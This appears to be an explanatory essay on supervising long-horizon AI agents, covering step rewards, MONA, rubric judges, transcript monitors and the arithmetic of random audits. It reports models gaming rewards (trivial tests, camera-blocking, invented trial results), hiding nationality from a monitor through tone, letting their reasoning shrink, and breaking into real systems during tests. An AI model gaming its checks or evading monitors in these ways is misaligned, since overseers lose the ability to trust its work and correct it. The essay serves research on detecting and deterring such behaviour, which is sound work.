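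In 2022 the research organisation Ought proposed breaking long tasks into short ones that people can judge separately. In a review of the evidence on iron supplements, one step might be to list the relevant trials and another to assess how reliable each one is. A person can judge either step fairly quickly, but finding out whether the review led to good advice could take years. Ought also expected pressure to train whole systems on their final results instead, because this usually gives a better score on whatever the developer measures.

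The early experiments used maths. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) trained models on school-level word problems. Rewarding only final answers led to about as many wrong answers as judging the steps, and needed less labelling. But correct reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a grader that checks only answers would miss. Among solutions with the right answer, the researchers cut the rate of faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

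OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) summarises a study by Lightman and colleagues on harder problems. They trained one reward model on step-by-step labels and another on final results, then used each to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The step-by-step reward model picked correct solutions more often, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. OpenAI cautioned that this might not hold outside maths. The comparison used finished solutions, so it didn't show what a model would learn from long training to score well with the step-by-step reward model.

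The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a more basic objection in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, which is that each visible step is the outcome of a hidden process. A model might think for five hours and then propose sending an email. An overseer who judges the email checks only the result of that thinking. Training on such judgements also teaches the model to propose steps that look better than they are.

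Byrnes still thought the method could solve a narrower problem. In the version he describes, overseers judge a small sample of proposed steps before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to each proposal. Training therefore can't reinforce a harmful action just because it improved the final result. He expected the method to hurt performance severely, but his reasoning assumed a kind of future AI that learns differently from today's language models.

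### Step rewards for agents

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes step-level supervision as a central problem in training these agents. Many methods now give agents a reward for each step, but some do so without judging the steps.

*AttnSR* (2026) traces the model's attention, which indicates how much the model drew on each piece of earlier text, from the final response back to earlier steps. It then rewards or penalises those steps according to whether the final result beat a running average. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, this improved performance and reduced the number of interactions by 29.9%. However, the method doesn't check any additional work, so if the final score ignores the power-failure trials, the step rewards can't show that those trials were fake.

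The same is true of AgentPRM. Yao and colleagues explain that it estimates a step's value by having the agent continue from that step several times. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls such estimates unreliable, and infeasible on long, complex tasks. Even perfect estimates couldn't recover a value that the final score leaves out, which is also the limitation of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem.

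*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) infers the reward for a step from what happens next. For example, an error message is evidence that the previous command was wrong. This adds information, but only about steps with visible consequences, and an invented trial doesn't produce an error message.

Other systems assess the steps themselves. *The Horizon Gap* cites SWE-TRACE, which grades the process of software work against rubrics. The weakness of this approach is that the judge can misgrade steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a step-level reward model favours plausible steps over valid ones, the agent may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

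### Approval instead of later results

Judging every step doesn't stop an agent from setting up a shortcut early and using it later, because ordinary reinforcement learning also strengthens the early step for the reward that follows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to cut this connection. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. The two methods train each action to maximise different quantities:

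- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the action's immediate reward + all later rewards
- MONA: the action's immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or a model, bases approval on how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing how the task turns out. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In the earlier example with a 400-step limit, skipping the untested half of the database work was worth about 0.23 because the agent used the saved time to double-check the rest. Under MONA, that later gain would not reinforce the decision to skip. Training would favour skipping only if the overseer thought it was a good idea at the time.

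In one of the paper's experiments, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judging model scored the tests for correctness, and the code earned reward for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, and then code that always returned that answer. With MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on held-out tests, although both methods used the same graders.

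In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the researchers, says the judging model probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had scored trivial and thorough tests equally, MONA would have given the model being trained no incentive to write thorough ones. The team didn't run that version. Lindner argues that a human overseer would also find trivial tests odd and rate them lower. That seems likely for this shortcut, but less likely for a shortcut that looks like ordinary work.

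In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then made each decision from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost none. The MONA model didn't convey nationality through tone, and it scored about as well as is possible without using it.

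The third experiment had more steps but used a simple grid instead of a language model. An agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the project's published data that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After training with MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

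That approval signal relied on exact knowledge of the intended behaviour, which developers don't have for real tasks. When Heath used a learned approval model instead, the best run still had no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. This run is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to discover the cheat.

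Approval also has to be independent of results. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and based approval on the copy's decision. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. The need for independence rules out many easy ways of producing step rewards, including running the agent onward from each step to see how often it succeeds.

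MONA's main drawback is that agents can't learn from delayed results that the overseer didn't foresee. If a file format looks sensible at step 30 but makes deletion fail at step 300, the failure doesn't lower the reward for choosing that format. The researchers give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which expert Go players at first took for a mistake and which would be hard to learn under MONA. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they consider cheating easier to detect and fix.

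MONA also doesn't prevent shortcuts within a single step. The Gemini model could still write code that listed the expected answers, and the team discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. The database agent could invent all ten trials in one step, and the overseer would have to notice. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but there are more of them, so the work of approving them grows with task length. The experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

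### Scoring an unfinished episode

Yao and colleagues' method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), reduces the computation needed for long episodes by stopping each training attempt after 40 turns. A judging model then scores the attempt against a rubric for that task. A stronger model writes the rubric beforehand by comparing earlier attempts that did well on the tests with attempts that did badly. The criteria include whether the agent found the relevant code and whether it checked for new faults after an edit.

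The researchers trained a small Qwen model on software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With CER it solved 51.6% of the test tasks, compared with 49.7% after training on full episodes graded by the final tests. CER also used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, not counting the work of collecting and testing the earlier attempts. A model trained on only the first 40 turns, with the final test results as its reward, solved 49.8%, so the gain seems to come from the rubric scores and not from the shorter episodes. The gain is small, though, and the published margins of error don't cover differences between training runs.

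CER also uses more groups of attempts for training. When the final tests determined the rewards, 34.3% of groups had identical rewards and so provided no training signal, while CER set aside only 9.9%. This could help on long tasks, where honest attempts often all fail. A rubric can still give credit to the better ones, so a lone successful shortcut should have less influence on training.

But CER can inherit the errors of the final tests. The researchers keep a new version of a rubric only if it ranks earlier attempts more like the tests do, and they adjust the weights of its criteria to improve that match. If agents that skipped the power-failure trials passed as many tests as agents that ran them, a criterion about running the trials would not improve the match. If skipping the trials left agents time to pass more tests, the criterion would make the match worse.

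The judge doesn't inherit everything from the tests, because its rubric scores often disagreed with the test results. Some of the disagreement may be useful, such as when the judge gives credit for careful work that the tests miss, and some is error. Yao and colleagues show that random errors shrink with the square root of the number of groups in an update. With 16 groups, as in their training runs, such errors would fall to a quarter. But a bias in the same direction in every group doesn't shrink, and a blind spot inherited from the tests would be such a bias.

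Stopping early also leaves the end of the task unchecked. The full episodes in this experiment averaged about 60 turns. The database agent would probably run its trials and write its report after the cutoff. CER then wouldn't reinforce the agent for inventing results, but it wouldn't teach it to run the trials.

### Judges that read transcripts

A judge with the full transcript can compare the database report with the trials the agent ran. If the judge's verdict affects the reward, training discourages the cheating it detects, but may also favour cheating it can't detect.

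*Steering RL Training*, the earlier version of Wong, Engels and Nanda's LeetCode experiment, tested two ways to use a monitor. One subtracted reward from answers that the monitor flagged as cheating, and the other left those answers out of the training update. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating at about zero, while leaving flagged answers out let it rise to 0.9%. The researchers suggest that it rose because the model could still earn reward for correct answers that also tried to replace the tests.

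A more realistic monitor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged each answer once without reasoning. It caught roughly 85–95% of the cheating answers, but it also flagged so many honest ones that its overall accuracy was only about 50%. Penalizing the answers it flagged still gave some protection, but when the researchers left those answers out instead, cheating took over in two of three runs. With both approaches, the model also learned less about solving the problems, probably because it lost reward for honest work.

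Models showed some signs of learning to evade their monitors. In runs where cheating took over, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. In one run the answers became unusually long, and the Claude judge was less accurate on long answers. In another, misleading code comments seemed to become more common. With so few runs, the researchers couldn't establish that the models were adapting to the monitors. But if extra length helps hide cheating, transcripts with hundreds of steps would give models much more room to hide it.

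Farquhar and colleagues describe how a more capable agent, if a scanner penalises it for sending malicious code, might learn to compress the code so that the scanner doesn't recognise it. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

Their loan experiment is less direct evidence of this than it seems. In a later post, *MONA three month later*, the team reports that the model hid nationality even when no monitor penalised it for mentioning it. They speculate that the model's ordinary safety training was responsible. So the experiment shows that a model can learn to pass information past a monitor, but not that the monitor's penalty caused it to learn this.

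Reasoning can also become less informative when the reward is flawed. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that monitors often missed cheating by models trained on flawed rewards. In some coding runs, the written reasoning of two open models from OpenAI shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left a monitor almost nothing to read.

A monitor can instead read the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while writing. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on these states and used its score as a penalty. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the classifier stayed accurate as the model changed. Its training labels counted attempted shortcuts even when they failed, so it could penalise shortcuts before the model found one that worked. However, the researchers had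 prompted the model to take shortcuts, and each attempt had at most three turns. It is still unknown whether internal monitoring works as well over hundreds of turns.

### Searching transcripts after the fact

Developers can avoid some of this pressure by using a monitor to find problems rather than to set rewards. Anthropic did this after its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which the model had internet access. Staff found a fourth incident among the missed transcripts while preparing material for METR.

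Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including logs from reinforcement learning environments and evaluations. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The two stages made the search much cheaper. The judge that Sanayei and colleagues tested on personal-assistant work cost about $3 per episode. At that price, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts would cost about $28 million, compared with about $1.4 billion for all 481 million. Anthropic's costs may be very different, since its transcripts vary in length and it didn't need to grade them against detailed criteria.

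A search like this works best for misconduct that leaves a distinctive trace. A simple scan can find a web address, but an invented power-failure trial may look like an ordinary table of results. The review stage can also miss misconduct. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the most serious of the incidents because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated. Nobody had trained the model against those monitors, so keeping a monitor out of training doesn't make it reliable.

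### Random audits

Developers may not need to check every episode. If audits are frequent enough and the penalty is large enough, cheating will lower the average reward even if most of it goes undetected.

Suppose an undetected shortcut earns a reward of 1, a caught one loses c, and honest work earns h on average. If a fraction a of episodes are audited and every audit catches the shortcut, the shortcut earns (1 − a) − ac on average. This is less than h when:

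a > (1 − h) / (1 + c)

| Average reward for honest work (h) | Caught shortcut scores 0 (c = 0) | Caught shortcut loses 1 (c = 1) | Caught shortcut loses 9 (c = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 47.5% | 9.5% |

Tasks on which honest work rarely succeeds need more audits, so longer tasks need more audits if they are harder to complete. But the required audit rate never exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1. If audits always work, longer tasks therefore can't make random auditing fail, although each audit takes longer. For the 512 episodes in each Qwen update, the two rates for c = 1 require 128 and about 243 audits. At the earlier estimate of $60 for a 400-call episode, these would cost about $7,700 and $14,600.

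*Steering RL Training* illustrates why the size of the penalty matters. Its penalty cancelled the reward for passing, so a cheating answer that the monitor caught scored about the same as a wrong answer, as in the c = 0 column. In one run, the monitor caught most of the cheating answers, but they still scored above average after penalties, so training kept reinforcing them.

Developers can save money by auditing only successful attempts, since a failed shortcut earns no reward. If honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, a group of 16 contains 0.8 honest successes on average. Auditing every success would take about one or two audits per group when one attempt cheats, compared with 7.6 if developers audited a random 47.5% of all attempts. But failed attempts to cheat would go unpunished, so the model may keep trying until it finds a shortcut that the audit misses.

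Very large penalties would further reduce the number of audits needed, but each false alarm would take more from an honest agent's score. Suppose h is 0.05, c is 9, and audits wrongly flag 10% of honest episodes. The developer would need to audit about 10.5% of episodes to make cheating unprofitable. Honest agents would then average about −0.04, so an agent would do better to submit nothing and score zero.

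Audits also miss some cheating. If an audit catches only a fraction d of shortcuts and never flags honest work, the required rate is the original one divided by d. A judge that caught 35% of shortcuts, like the one in BenchShield, would need to audit 71% of episodes when h is 0.5 and c is 1. When h is 0.05, it would need to audit 136%, which is impossible, so the developer would have to raise the penalty or improve the judge. (The BenchShield judge also raised many false alarms, which this calculation ignores.)

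Longer tasks can make fakes harder to catch. Suppose an audit rereads 20 random steps and the agent has faked one. The audit has a 5% chance of finding the fake in a 400-step episode and a 0.5% chance in a 4,000-step one. With h at 0.5, auditing every episode would deter the fake only if c were above 9 in the first case and above 99 in the second. An audit that reread a fixed share of the steps, or started with the results that are easiest to invent, would avoid this problem. But no audit rate would deter a kind of fake that the auditor never recognises.
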